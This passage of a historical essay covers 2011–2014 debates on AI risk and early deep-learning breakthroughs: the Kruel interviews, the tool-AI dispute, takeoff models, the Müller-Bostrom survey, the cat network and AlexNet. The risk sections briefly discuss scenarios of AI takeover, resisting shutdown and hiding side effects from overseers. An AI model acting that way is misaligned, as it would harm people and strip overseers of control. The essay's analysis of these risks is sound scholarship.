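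### Shane Legg's interview

Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel emailed researchers to find out how much academics had thought about AI risk. He published their answers in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. He changed his questions over time, so the answers aren't strictly comparable.

Shane Legg replied in 2011. He had recently co-founded DeepMind, and his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, concerned theoretical models of superintelligent machines. The Institute's Canadian branch had awarded him a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars, so he was not an outside judge of its ideas. But his answers about the danger of AGI carry unusual weight because he was trying to build it.

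Kruel asked for dates for human-level AI, assuming no wars or disasters and favourable political and economic conditions. Legg gave a 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. On 31 December 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was keeping his older forecast, a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. If the years are counted from 2011, this curve reaches 90 per cent around 2036, well before the 2050 he gave Kruel. Legg was evidently surer of the late 2020s than of the range of dates around them. He also expected, within eight years, an impressive "proto-AGI", a system that has learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and can solve simple new problems.

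When Kruel asked about the chance of human extinction from badly made AI, Legg said it depended on the period. He expected humanity to die out eventually, probably with technology playing a part. He put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged human suffering was quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently.

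He considered AI the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He thought the people who understood the first human-level machine would probably scale it up well past human ability, rather than it advancing rapidly on its own. He expected that it would then probably start to improve itself. Self-improvement could be very fast, or it could be impossible if extra computing power brought sharply diminishing gains in intelligence.

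Kruel also asked whether researchers should find out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg saw "a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work. He thought they could usefully study some theoretical questions, but that abstract analysis without a concrete understanding of AGI would be very shaky. Goertzel had reached a similar conclusion. If they were right, much of the work needed for safety would also bring AGI closer, and people would have to do it in the right order while competing with one another.

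Legg thought risk research needed much more money, but that the main obstacle was cultural. He believed serious study would stay on the fringe until more people expected human-level AI in their lifetimes. He thought awareness of the risk was too low, but warned that raising it could backfire, because by the time mainstream researchers started to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. He suggested that a sign AGI was close would be a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw sensory input and transfer its understanding from one game to another.

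Michael Littman, an American specialist in reinforcement learning, gave Kruel much later dates of 2050, 2062 and 2112 for the same three probabilities. He put the chance of extinction from badly made AI close to zero. In his view, intelligence grows through experiments in the real world, and a machine can't replace them with introspection, however clever it is. This objection is more effective against a takeoff within hours or days than against one that takes years, because in that time a machine could run many experiments or have people run them.

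Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on neural networks and self-improving programs in Switzerland, was closer to Legg on how far self-improvement might go. He thought a rapid rise to superhuman ability was quite likely within a few decades, partly because he believed his own group's theoretical work was nearly complete. But he expected that attempts to allow only provably friendly machines would fail, because once somebody published a working recipe, many users would give the machines many different goals. This objection would apply even if the Institute fully succeeded in designing a safe machine, since the design would protect people only if everybody used it.

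### Allen and Kurzweil on the complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT's *Technology Review*. They argued about dates more than danger. They disputed a prediction by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, that a singularity would occur around 2045. Kurzweil based this date on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technologies such as computing improve exponentially.

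Allen and Greaves replied that faster hardware isn't enough without the right software. The outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways to get that software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They expected the first to meet a "complexity brake". They wrote, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because each discovery reveals more that scientists have yet to explain. If so, research effort can grow exponentially while understanding grows much more slowly.

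They thought duplicating a brain would need much of the same knowledge. To simulate how a bird flies, for example, a programmer needs both a complete diagram of its anatomy and an understanding of how the parts work together. As for building intelligence from scratch, they called existing AI systems brittle and unable to generalise. Watson's answer of "Toronto" earlier that year fits that description.

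Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001. He wrote that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, of which perhaps half concern the brain. That is far too little to specify every connection separately, so the brain's basic design must repeat a limited number of patterns. He also denied that software had stood still. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving one benchmark problem in production planning, with better processors accounting for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000.

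The genome argument repeats one Larry Page made in 2007, with a smaller number, and it still gives no method for finding the brain's design. But it does weaken the complexity brake, because some of the variety that neuroscientists see in adult brains may come from growth and learning, which engineers wouldn't have to copy. The planning benchmark is less relevant, because its programmers knew exactly what a correct solution was, and nobody had a comparable definition of general intelligence.

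Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, raised a different objection: scanning lets people model and simulate systems without understanding them. A scan might get around the complexity brake if it recorded both the wiring that IBM's cat-scale simulation lacked and how each connection behaves. In 2011, no laboratory could make such a scan of a mammal's whole brain.

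Allen and Greaves made a good case that faster computers alone were no reason to expect human-level AI by 2045. Their case was weaker against machine learning, in which a program can find a solution that its makers don't understand. It is also only limited reassurance about danger, since they thought sustained effort could eventually explain the brain, and a delay only helps if people use the time.

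### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on tool AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, an essay on why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors. He argued, among other things, that the Institute had neglected what he called tool AI, a simple alternative to a machine that acts on its own goals. Tool AI would compute answers and display them for a person to act on.

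His example was Google Maps, which planned routes far better than he could. It considered many possible routes, scored them by factors such as distance and traffic, and displayed the best. The user could follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. Google Maps had no goal that depended on the user following the route, so it had no reason to deceive anyone.

In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both use the available data to calculate which action would maximize some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool only reports it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Because an agent needs the same calculation, he expected developers to have a working tool before they had an agent. They could then inspect the tool's plans before anyone carried them out, or even use it to help design a safe agent. If he was right, Omohundro's chess robot was a poor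 model for AGI in general, since a system that only displays chess moves has no reason to resist being switched off.

Yudkowsky answered in June with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He pointed out that leading AI researchers hadn't been proposing tool AI either, so the Institute could hardly have ignored an obvious solution. His main argument was that Google Maps is safe because its problem is narrow. The programmers know that users want to arrive quickly. The possible steps are roads, and people can easily judge the result. A general planner would have to choose among actions of every kind, with far more consequences than it could show anybody. To decide which consequences to show, it would need to know what people care about, which was the problem tool AI was supposed to avoid.

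Suppose a health ministry asks such a system how to minimise infections in an epidemic. The best-scoring plan relies on a drug that makes some patients infertile 20 years later. Plans are scored only on infections, so nothing in the scoring would make the program mention the infertility. The officials can reject the plan, but only if they find out about this effect. A list of every predicted consequence would be too long to read, and a short summary requires a judgement about what matters.

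Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents still has some value. A tool's user can refuse its plan, a safeguard that an agent's owner lacks, and a tool that leaves out a side effect by accident is less dangerous than a machine that hides one. But the safeguard depends on how well people can judge the plans, so it weakens as the plans get harder to follow.

Karnofsky's proposal also depends on people wanting to stay involved in decisions. Google was already testing cars that drove themselves, and their passengers did not approve each turn. The company had a commercial reason to let software act on its own, which Karnofsky wanted to avoid, because customers would rather not spend time and attention checking every decision.

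### Yudkowsky on the returns to self-improvement

By 2013 most of these disputes had led to the question behind Chalmers's proportionality thesis of how much one improvement in a machine's intelligence helps with the next. Yudkowsky addressed it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a long technical report from that year. The report followed a 2008 debate on Hanson's blog about whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. The collected exchanges of Hanson and Yudkowsky include it as a late chapter.

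Yudkowsky called the central quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a machine or a group of researchers gains in thinking ability from the thinking it puts into improvements. In the paper, he looked for evidence of the size of that return in human evolution, computer hardware and chess programs. For example, human brains are roughly four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so evolution would probably not have kept enlarging the brain if each increase had brought much less benefit than the one before. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against sharply diminishing returns, but he accepted that people could interpret such histories differently. He proposed that each side write down its growth curve and state which observations would refute it.

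A simple illustrative equation shows why the return matters. Suppose a machine's intelligence, I, starts at 1 in some unit and grows at the rate dI/dt = 0.1 × I^p, with time in years. Here p measures how strongly existing intelligence helps to produce more.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | grows without bound |

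With p = 0.5, intelligence keeps rising but at a falling percentage rate. With p = 1, it grows by the same percentage every year, like money at compound interest. With p = 2, the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which has no finite value at ten years. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so some limit on energy, hardware or experiments would have to slow its growth before then.

After one year the three curves are less than 1 per cent apart. Someone with a year of noisy measurements couldn't tell steady growth from the start of an explosion. The equation also keeps p constant, although a machine might easily run out of simple improvements.

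The value of p also affects how much a company with Google's resources should worry outsiders. Suppose that more computers give one project a starting value of 1.1 while a rival starts at 1. With p = 0.5, the 10 per cent lead shrinks to under 7 per cent after ten years. With p = 1, it stays at 10 per cent. With p = 2, the leader reaches its explosion after about nine years and one month, when the rival is only at 11, so a modest head start could be decisive. If p is low, Hanson's picture of many competing projects is more realistic. In practice, projects also buy machines, hire people and copy one another, which makes a lead harder to predict.

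### The Müller and Bostrom survey

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed expert opinion between late 2012 and mid-2013 and published the results as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They invited 549 people, and 170 (31 per cent) replied.

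| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| People at two AGI conferences in Oxford in 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

Across all respondents, the median years for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of its arrival, and 75 per cent within 30 years. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad long-term outcome for humanity at about 31 per cent, including 18 per cent for an extremely bad one, such as an existential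 catastrophe.

Those averages depend heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom asked. Participants in the philosophy and AGI conferences sent 115 of the 170 replies, and people who attend an AGI conference are more likely than most researchers to think AGI is possible fairly soon. The most cited authors sent only 29 replies. Their median year for a 50 per cent chance was ten years later than the overall figure, and on average they put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 8 per cent.

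Non-response may matter more than the choice of groups. Among the 100 most cited authors, 71 didn't reply. Some were probably busy, but others may have thought the questions silly. If all 71 expected high-level machine intelligence after 2100, the median for the whole group would also fall after 2100. The survey can't show what a typical AI researcher believed in 2013, but at least some of the field's most cited people were willing to estimate a date for human-level machines and to put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent. Nothing in the AAAI panel's report four years earlier had indicated this.

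## The results of 2011 and 2012 that made large neural networks a company matter

Deep neural networks produced much of the progress in machine perception that Bart Selman later credited with changing researchers' minds. In August 2011, Microsoft researchers reported that a deep network cut a speech recogniser's errors by a third. In June 2012, Google described a network with a billion connections that had learned from unlabelled YouTube frames. That October, three researchers from Toronto won the main contest in image recognition by a wide margin, using networks trained on two graphics cards.

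Google, Microsoft and IBM already had products that depended on recognising speech or images. Lower error rates would improve those products, so the companies had reason to want these methods even if they didn't believe in general intelligence.

### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser of 2010 cut a recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and combined three models. An acoustic model estimated how well each frame fitted each of several thousand sound states, such as the start of the "a" sound between the "c" and "t" of "cat". A hidden Markov model specified which states could follow one another and how probable each step was. A language model, much like the phrase counter that Brants and his colleagues built for translation, scored sequences of words. The recogniser then searched for the sentence with the best combined score.

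The acoustic model was usually a Gaussian mixture, which represents each state by a set of overlapping bell curves. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, illustrate its main weakness with points that lie close to the surface of a sphere. A suitable model can describe these points with a few numbers, but a Gaussian mixture needs a great many because it has to cover the surface patch by patch. They expected speech to have a similarly simple underlying structure, since a speaker produces it by varying a fairly small number of things.

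Research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM replaced the Gaussian mixture with a deep network and left the rest of the recogniser in place. In a typical version, the network takes 11 consecutive frames and outputs a probability for each state. The hidden Markov model instead needs the probability of the sound given the state. The software gets this, up to a constant factor, by dividing each of the network's probabilities by how often that state occurs in the training data.

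Suppose silence makes up 20 per cent of the training frames and a rare vowel state makes up 0.1 per cent. If the network gives silence a probability of 0.30 and the vowel 0.01, dividing each probability by the state's share of the frames gives 1.5 for silence and 10 for the vowel. The sound is therefore stronger evidence for the vowel than for silence. The hidden Markov model separately accounts for how likely the vowel is at that point in the sentence.

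Training the neural network required a label for every frame of audio, far too many for people to write by hand. An existing Gaussian-mixture recogniser produced the labels by aligning each recording with its transcript. Microsoft's researchers found that the network's results improved when a better recogniser produced the labels.

In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu tested a deep neural network on Switchboard, a public benchmark of recorded telephone conversations. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, fell from 27.4 per cent with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5 per cent with the deep network. Hinton and colleagues analysed where the improvement came from.

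| Acoustic model | Hours of training speech | Adjustable numbers (millions) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 | 29.4 | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, single frames | 309 | 43.6 | 29.4% |
| The same, with ten neighbouring frames added | 309 | 45.1 | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 309 | 45.1 | 19.6% |
| The same, with more accurate frame labels | 309 | 45.1 | 18.6% |
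| The same, with most weights set to zero | 309 | 15.2 | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures adapted to each speaker | 2,000 | 102.4 | 18.6% |

Depth made the largest difference. Going from one hidden layer to seven, with the number of weights held at 45 million, cut the error rate by about six percentage points. The final network also matched a Gaussian system trained on more than six times as much speech.

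The largest reduction in errors that the groups reported was one third. Microsoft's sentence error rate for Bing voice search fell from 36.2 to 30.4 per cent. Google's word error rate for phone dictation and search queries fell from 16.0 to 12.3 per cent, although the older system had been trained on much more data. IBM's word error rate for broadcast news fell only from 18.8 to 17.5 per cent, and Google's for YouTube videos from 52.3 to 47.6 per cent. But competing companies had all found an improvement on their own data, so it was hard to dismiss as a peculiarity of one laboratory or benchmark.

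The speech results were less encouraging about unlabelled data. In 2006 Hinton had helped revive deep networks with a method called pretraining, which sets the weights one layer at a time to capture patterns in unlabelled data before ordinary training with labels adjusts them. Pretraining lowered the error rate on Switchboard by less than one percentage point, and Hinton and colleagues concluded that carefully chosen random starting weights could save about as much training time as pretraining did. In Microsoft's voice search, extra unlabelled speech raised the share of correct sentences from 69.6 to 69.8 per cent, while the same amount of labelled speech raised it to 71.7 per cent.

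Hinton and his co-authors thought the networks' biggest disadvantage was that they were hard to train on large clusters of computers. A graphics card, which performs many simple calculations at once, made training ten to a hundred times faster, but the final stage, which used labeled data, remained a serious bottleneck.

### How Google trained the "cat" network

In 2011 a team at X, Google's laboratory for long-range projects, began training neural networks on the company's computer clusters. Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, led the work with Andrew Ng, who was visiting from Stanford. According to X's *Brain*, a page on the project's history, the team wanted to move neural networks from the laboratory into everyday products much faster. The team moved from X to Google proper in late 2012, as Google Brain.

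In a Google blog post, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, Dean and Ng (2012) gave two reasons for the team's first large experiment. The first was that labels are expensive, because a program that distinguishes cars from motorcycles might need tens of thousands of labelled pictures. The second was that most neural networks had been small, with 1 to 10 million connections, and the team suspected that much larger ones would be more accurate.

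Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, describe the experiment. They took one frame from each of ten million YouTube videos, scaled to 200 by 200 pixels, and used the frames to train an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input under some restriction. Nobody has to label anything, because each image is its own correct answer. For an image x, training adjusts the weights at each stage of the network to make this sum as small as possible on average:

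‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + 0.1 × Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

The weights W₁ turn the image into a set of feature responses, W₁ᵀx, and the weights W₂ turn those responses into an approximate copy of the image. The first term is the squared difference between the copy and the original. The second term is a penalty on the responses, computed by squaring them, adding the squares within small groups called pools, and taking the square root of each pool's total. Hⱼ specifies which features belong to pool j, and ε is a small constant.

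For example, suppose an image makes four features each respond with a strength of 1, ignoring ε. If all four belong to one pool, the penalty term adds √4 = 2 before the multiplication by 0.1. If they belong to four different pools, it adds 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Training therefore tends to put features that respond to similar things into the same pool, such as detectors for one edge in slightly different positions. The pool's overall response then changes little when the edge moves slightly.

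The network has three stages, each consisting of three layers:

- The filtering layer computes the features. In the first stage, each feature looks at a patch of 18 by 18 pixels.
- The pooling layer combines neighbouring features into pools.
- The normalisation layer subtracts the local average and divides by the local variation, which reduces the effect of differences in brightness and contrast.

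Each stage works on the output of the one before, and the stages have nine layers in all. Only the three filtering layers have weights that change during training. They have about a billion such weights in total, roughly a hundred times as many as the large networks that Le and his colleagues cite for comparison.

No single machine could train a network of this size in a reasonable time, so the team wrote software called DistBelief. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes how it splits one network across many machines. In the YouTube experiment, one copy of the network occupied 169 machines with 16 processor cores each. One machine might hold the weights for the left side of the image and another the weights for the centre. Because each unit connects only to a small region of the layer below, the machines had to exchange mostly the values near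 the borders between regions.

How much a network speeds up when spread across several machines depends on its structure. In tests by Dean and colleagues, an image network with 1.7 billion weights ran more than 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one. A speech network in which every unit connects to the whole layer below ran only 2.2 times faster on eight machines, and adding more slowed it down.

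DistBelief also trained several copies of the network at once. The YouTube experiment used five, each with a fifth of the images. A set of parameter servers held the shared weights, and each copy repeated the same cycle:

1. It fetched the current weights from the parameter servers.
2. It worked out from 100 images how each weight should change.
3. It sent the changes to the servers, which applied them straight away.

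The copies didn't wait for one another, so a machine that broke down delayed only its own copy. But corrections could be out of date. Suppose two copies both read a weight as 2.0, and each calculates that it should fall by 0.1. The servers apply both corrections and the weight becomes 1.8, although the second copy might have calculated a smaller correction from the updated weight of 1.9. Dean and colleagues acknowledged that there was little theory to show that this was safe for deep networks, but in practice it worked remarkably well.

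The five copies of the model ran on 169 machines each, or 845 in total, in a cluster of about 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores. The parameter servers presumably ran on some of the rest. Training took three days. DistBelief was short-lived because it couldn't spread training across graphics cards, but a later blog post, *Google DistBelief paper* (2017), credits it with bringing the parameter server to deep learning, where it was still in use in 2017.

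### What the network recognised

An autoencoder has no output labelled "face" or "cat", so Le and colleagues tested whether any unit in the network had come to respond to faces. They recorded how strongly each unit responded to each of 37,000 labelled test images, of which 13,026 were faces. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds, counted every response above the threshold as "face", and kept the threshold that gave the most correct answers. They did the same for several simpler methods.

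| Method | Correct on the face test |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the network before training | 67.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer after training | 71.0% |
| Best unit after training without faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 random linear filters | 74.0% |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7% |

A linear filter here is an image patch from the training set used as a template. The program scores each test image by its similarity to the template. The best template classified 74 per cent of the images correctly. The network's best unit did about eight percentage points better than this very crude method, but it still misclassified nearly 6,800 of the 37,000 images.

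In the most informative test, Le and his colleagues used an existing face detector to remove images containing faces from the training data, then trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent, so the original unit's ability came largely from training on faces, not just from the network's design. The original unit also kept responding when the researchers enlarged, shifted or turned a face, changes that simple templates handle badly.

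The network learned without labels, but the researchers needed labelled images to find its face unit and set the threshold. Because they used the same images for the final score, 81.7 per cent is probably a little too high. The simpler methods had the same advantage, so their comparison with the network is reasonably fair.

Le and his colleagues noticed that body parts and pets were the most common objects in the YouTube images, so they later looked for units that responded to these as well. The cat result became famous, although it was the weakest of their three, behind faces and human bodies. The best unit for cat faces was right 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no cat".

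Dean and Ng encouraged this. They compared the network to a very small "newborn brain" that watches YouTube for a week, and wrote that to their amusement one unit had learned to respond strongly to cats. In *Google team*, Owano (2012) wrote on the news site Phys.org that computers "can teach themselves to recognize cats". X later claimed on its history page, wrongly, that the team had fed the network images of cats from ten million videos. The network was in fact given random frames from YouTube videos and had to pick out cats from everything else, which is a more interesting result.

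The network processed still frames, one from each video clip, with no sound and no information about how things move. A newborn, by contrast, sees the same objects from many angles and can eventually reach for them. The experiment showed that large numbers of unlabelled pictures are enough to produce a rough detector for a common object. Le and his colleagues took this as support for the idea that a baby could in principle learn to group faces together without being taught.

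"Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" described its network as tiny beside the human visual cortex, which has about a million times as many neurons and synapses. Dean and Ng put the connections in a whole adult brain at around 100 trillion, or 100,000 times the network's billion. These figures conflict, because the first implies more synapses in the visual cortex than the second gives for the whole brain, but estimates of the number of synapses vary widely. Ng told reporters that equating the network's weights with synapses was "a loose and frankly awful analogy".

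IBM's cat-scale simulation had nearly 9,000 times as many connections as Google's network. Google's network could recognise cats, though poorly, because its learning rule had adjusted its connections in response to real images.

The result that impressed specialists came from a separate experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by people into categories. Le and his colleagues first trained the network on unlabelled pictures from YouTube and ImageNet. They then added a classifier for each of about 20,000 categories and, this time using labelled photographs, adjusted the whole network on 2,000 machines for a week. The network chose the right category 15.8 per cent of the time. The best previous result was 9.3 per cent, and random guessing would be right about once in 20,000 tries.

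The paper's own comparison suggests that about two thirds of this 70 per cent improvement came from training a very large network with labels and one third from the unlabelled pictures, though Dean and Ng attributed the improvement to unlabelled data. The same network reached 13.6 per cent when it learned from labelled photographs alone. On an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, the unlabelled pictures mattered more. The network scored 16.1 per cent without them and 19.2 per cent with them, against a previous best of 16.7 per cent.

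### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet's organisers also ran an annual contest with 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. Each program could offer five guesses per photograph, and its top-five error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In October 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with a top-five error of 15.3 per cent. The best competing team had 26.2 per cent. (Google's 15.8 per cent was the share of right answers on a much harder test, so the two figures are similar only by coincidence.)

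*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 650,000 units and 60 million weights, which learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. The first five of its eight layers with weights are convolutional, a design that LeCun had used to read handwriting since about 1989. In a convolutional layer, a small filter moves across the image and uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere.

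Using the same weights at every position greatly reduces the number needed. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights per filter and about 35,000 in total. If each of the roughly 3,000 positions had its own weights, the layer would need more than 100 million. Google's network did give each position its own weights, which partly explains why it had a billion weights and why the number of weights is a poor guide to what a network can do.

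Krizhevsky and his colleagues also made training faster by replacing the logistic function in each unit with one that returns zero for a negative total and leaves a positive total unchanged. When the total is positive, the new function passes back the whole correction signal, so far less of the signal is lost on the way to the lower layers.

The network had 60 million weights and only 1.2 million photographs to learn from, so it could easily have memorised them. To prevent this, the researchers trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs. They also used dropout, a technique from Hinton's group that switches off half the units in a layer at random for each training image, so that no unit can rely too heavily on particular others.

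The network was too large for one ordinary video-gaming graphics card with three gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky put half the units on each of two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. A single network of this kind had a top-five error of about 18 per cent, and the winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks.

The contest result was more persuasive than Google's. The entrants didn't have the correct answers for the test photographs, so nobody could tune a program to them, and the other teams had a strong incentive to get good results from the older methods. The main network learned only from labelled pictures. The large improvements in speech and image recognition therefore came mostly from labelled data, although the public had heard most about the machine that learned without it.

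### How general the methods were

The same methods worked on very different kinds of data. Microsoft's researchers developed their training procedure for short voice searches and applied it unchanged to telephone conversations. Google used DistBelief for both speech and images. In each case, the lower layers learned to detect useful features that experts had previously designed by hand. Engineers could adapt a deep network to a new task by training it on new data, with much less new programming than Watson needed.

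The trained networks were narrow. Krizhevsky's network assigned every photograph to one of its 1,000 categories, even if none fitted. A speech network could do nothing with a photograph. Some learning transferred within vision, since training on pictures from YouTube helped with ImageNet, but nobody had shown that training on images helped a network recognize speech, or that training on either helped it reason.

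Shane Legg's "proto-AGI" would have to combine several such abilities in one system. By the end of 2012 researchers had greatly improved machine vision and hearing, but in separate systems that took no actions. Researchers could not learn from these networks whether a capable machine would seek resources or resist shutdown, because doing so would not have helped any of them perform its task. A network that learned to act came only in 2013, with DeepMind's Atari player.

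The results weakened Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's argument about a "complexity brake". The network learned a rough description of a face, though nobody at Google had worked out how to describe one to a computer. Researchers could no longer assume they had to understand an ability before they could build it, though it didn't follow that a larger network would learn to plan or hold a conversation.

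### Whether computation was now the limit

In June 2012, a Google employee with a background in robotics wrote about Le's paper in a personal blog post, *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*. The post ranks the work as more important in the long term than the company's self-driving cars, and concludes that "raw computation is now the key limiting factor for machine learning". The writer argued that a computer a million times faster would have made little difference during the previous 20 years, because nobody knew a good way to use it with methods such as support vector machines. Deep networks, however, seemed to keep improving as they grew, and the writer thought they offered a "meaningful chance" of machines that could learn as well as animals do.

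This was close to Larry Page's bet on computation, but the blogger was more cautious. The blogger argued that even someone with a data centre from 2050 couldn't solve machine learning immediately, because researchers chose the number and width of layers more or less arbitrarily and didn't understand why training sometimes stalled. Some networks came close to the record for reading handwritten digits but failed to learn from digits with inverted colours. Google's ImageNet classifier was still wrong about 85 per cent of the time.

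Le's own experiments support the caution. For comparison, his team trained more conventional deep autoencoders and a clustering method called K-means, again using 1,000 machines for three days. None of them scored above 72.5 per cent on the face test, which is worse than the best random template. The same amount of computing power gave very different results with different algorithms. The team also changed the size of the network, the images and the data set together, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

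The Toronto network is evidence for both sides. It needed far more computation than researchers could afford ten years earlier, but it ran on two graphics cards that a student could buy. It also relied on better algorithms, including dropout, which Hinton had just begun to present in talks when Google published its result.

In 2013 Adam Coates, Ng and four colleagues reported in *Deep Learning with COTS HPC Systems* that they had trained networks with a billion weights, the size of Google's, in a couple of days on three machines with graphics cards and fast connections between them. Google had needed 1,000 machines mostly because their processors were badly suited to the job. With 16 machines, Coates's team could train networks of more than 11 billion weights.

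Dean and his colleagues had shown that a big enough cluster could still train a network faster than a single graphics card. Their cluster trained a speech network to the same accuracy in less than a tenth of the time, though the fastest method ran 200 copies of the network at once. That speed was worth paying for if a company wanted to improve a product quickly. But it was no longer clear that only a company like Google could train the largest networks.

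Computation was therefore a limit in 2012, but a well-equipped university laboratory could overcome it. Experience in making deep networks learn was harder to replace, because training, as the Google blogger put it, "still owes a lot to black magic". Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton were among the few researchers who had that experience, and Google bought their new company in March 2013.

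## Hiring, acquisitions and new laboratories, late 2012 to 2014

In 2012 Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company, DNNresearch, which had no product. Its value lay in its three founders and what they knew about training deep networks. Over the next two years Google, Facebook, Baidu and Microsoft competed for people with the same skills. In the same period IBM reorganised around Watson, and Vicarious, a San Francisco start-up, raised money from some of the best-known people in technology by promising a machine that thinks like a person.

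### The auction of Hinton's company

Hinton sold DNNresearch by auction in December 2012, during the field's main conference, then called NIPS. According to a 3M company blog, the bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, still an independent start-up, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. That is nearly $15 million per person. When Google bought DeepMind a year later, it reportedly paid $400 million to $500 million for about 50 employees, or $8 million to $10 million each.

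The public learned almost none of this at the time. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013), dated 12 March, gives no price and mentions no other bidder. Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, brought the story of the auction to a wide audience with his 2021 book *Genius Makers*. In a talk that year at the Computer History Museum, he said the price was $44 million for Hinton and two colleagues. Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines*, a summary of a later podcast with Metz, adds that Hinton stopped the bidding at that figure because he preferred to work with Google. If so, the bidders might have paid more.

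Hinton apparently formed the company to sell it. According to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, a second-hand summary of a conversation between the two men, he explained that acquisition money is about ten times bigger than salary money. Jacobs (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, confirms that they discussed the auction and Hinton's start at Google as a "64-year-old intern" under Dean.

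The university listed speech recognition, computer vision and language understanding as the likely uses, and Hinton said he wanted to help Google apply deep learning to "systems that help people". Nobody involved in the sale spoke of AGI. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, and Hinton divided his time between the company and the university.

Chuck Rosenberg of Google wrote in *Improving Photo Search* (2013) that the company had turned research from an academic laboratory into a product in little more than six months. Users of Google's social network could search their own photographs for "sunset" or "flower" without having labelled them. The software used the design of the network that had won the ImageNet contest.

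The new employees also kept publishing. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le trained a pair of networks to translate English into French. The first processes the English sentence one word at a time, updating a list of 8,000 numbers. The second starts from the finished list and produces the French sentence one word at a time. Translation improved considerably when the researchers fed in the English words in reverse order, probably because this put the first English words close to the first French ones. Five of these pairs combined scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. A phrase-counting system, the older approach, scored 33.3.

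The gain was small, but the networks learned only from pairs of sentences, without phrase tables or grammar. The same design could in principle turn any sequence into any other, such as a question into an answer. The paper is about translation and makes no claim about general intelligence.

### Kurzweil at Google

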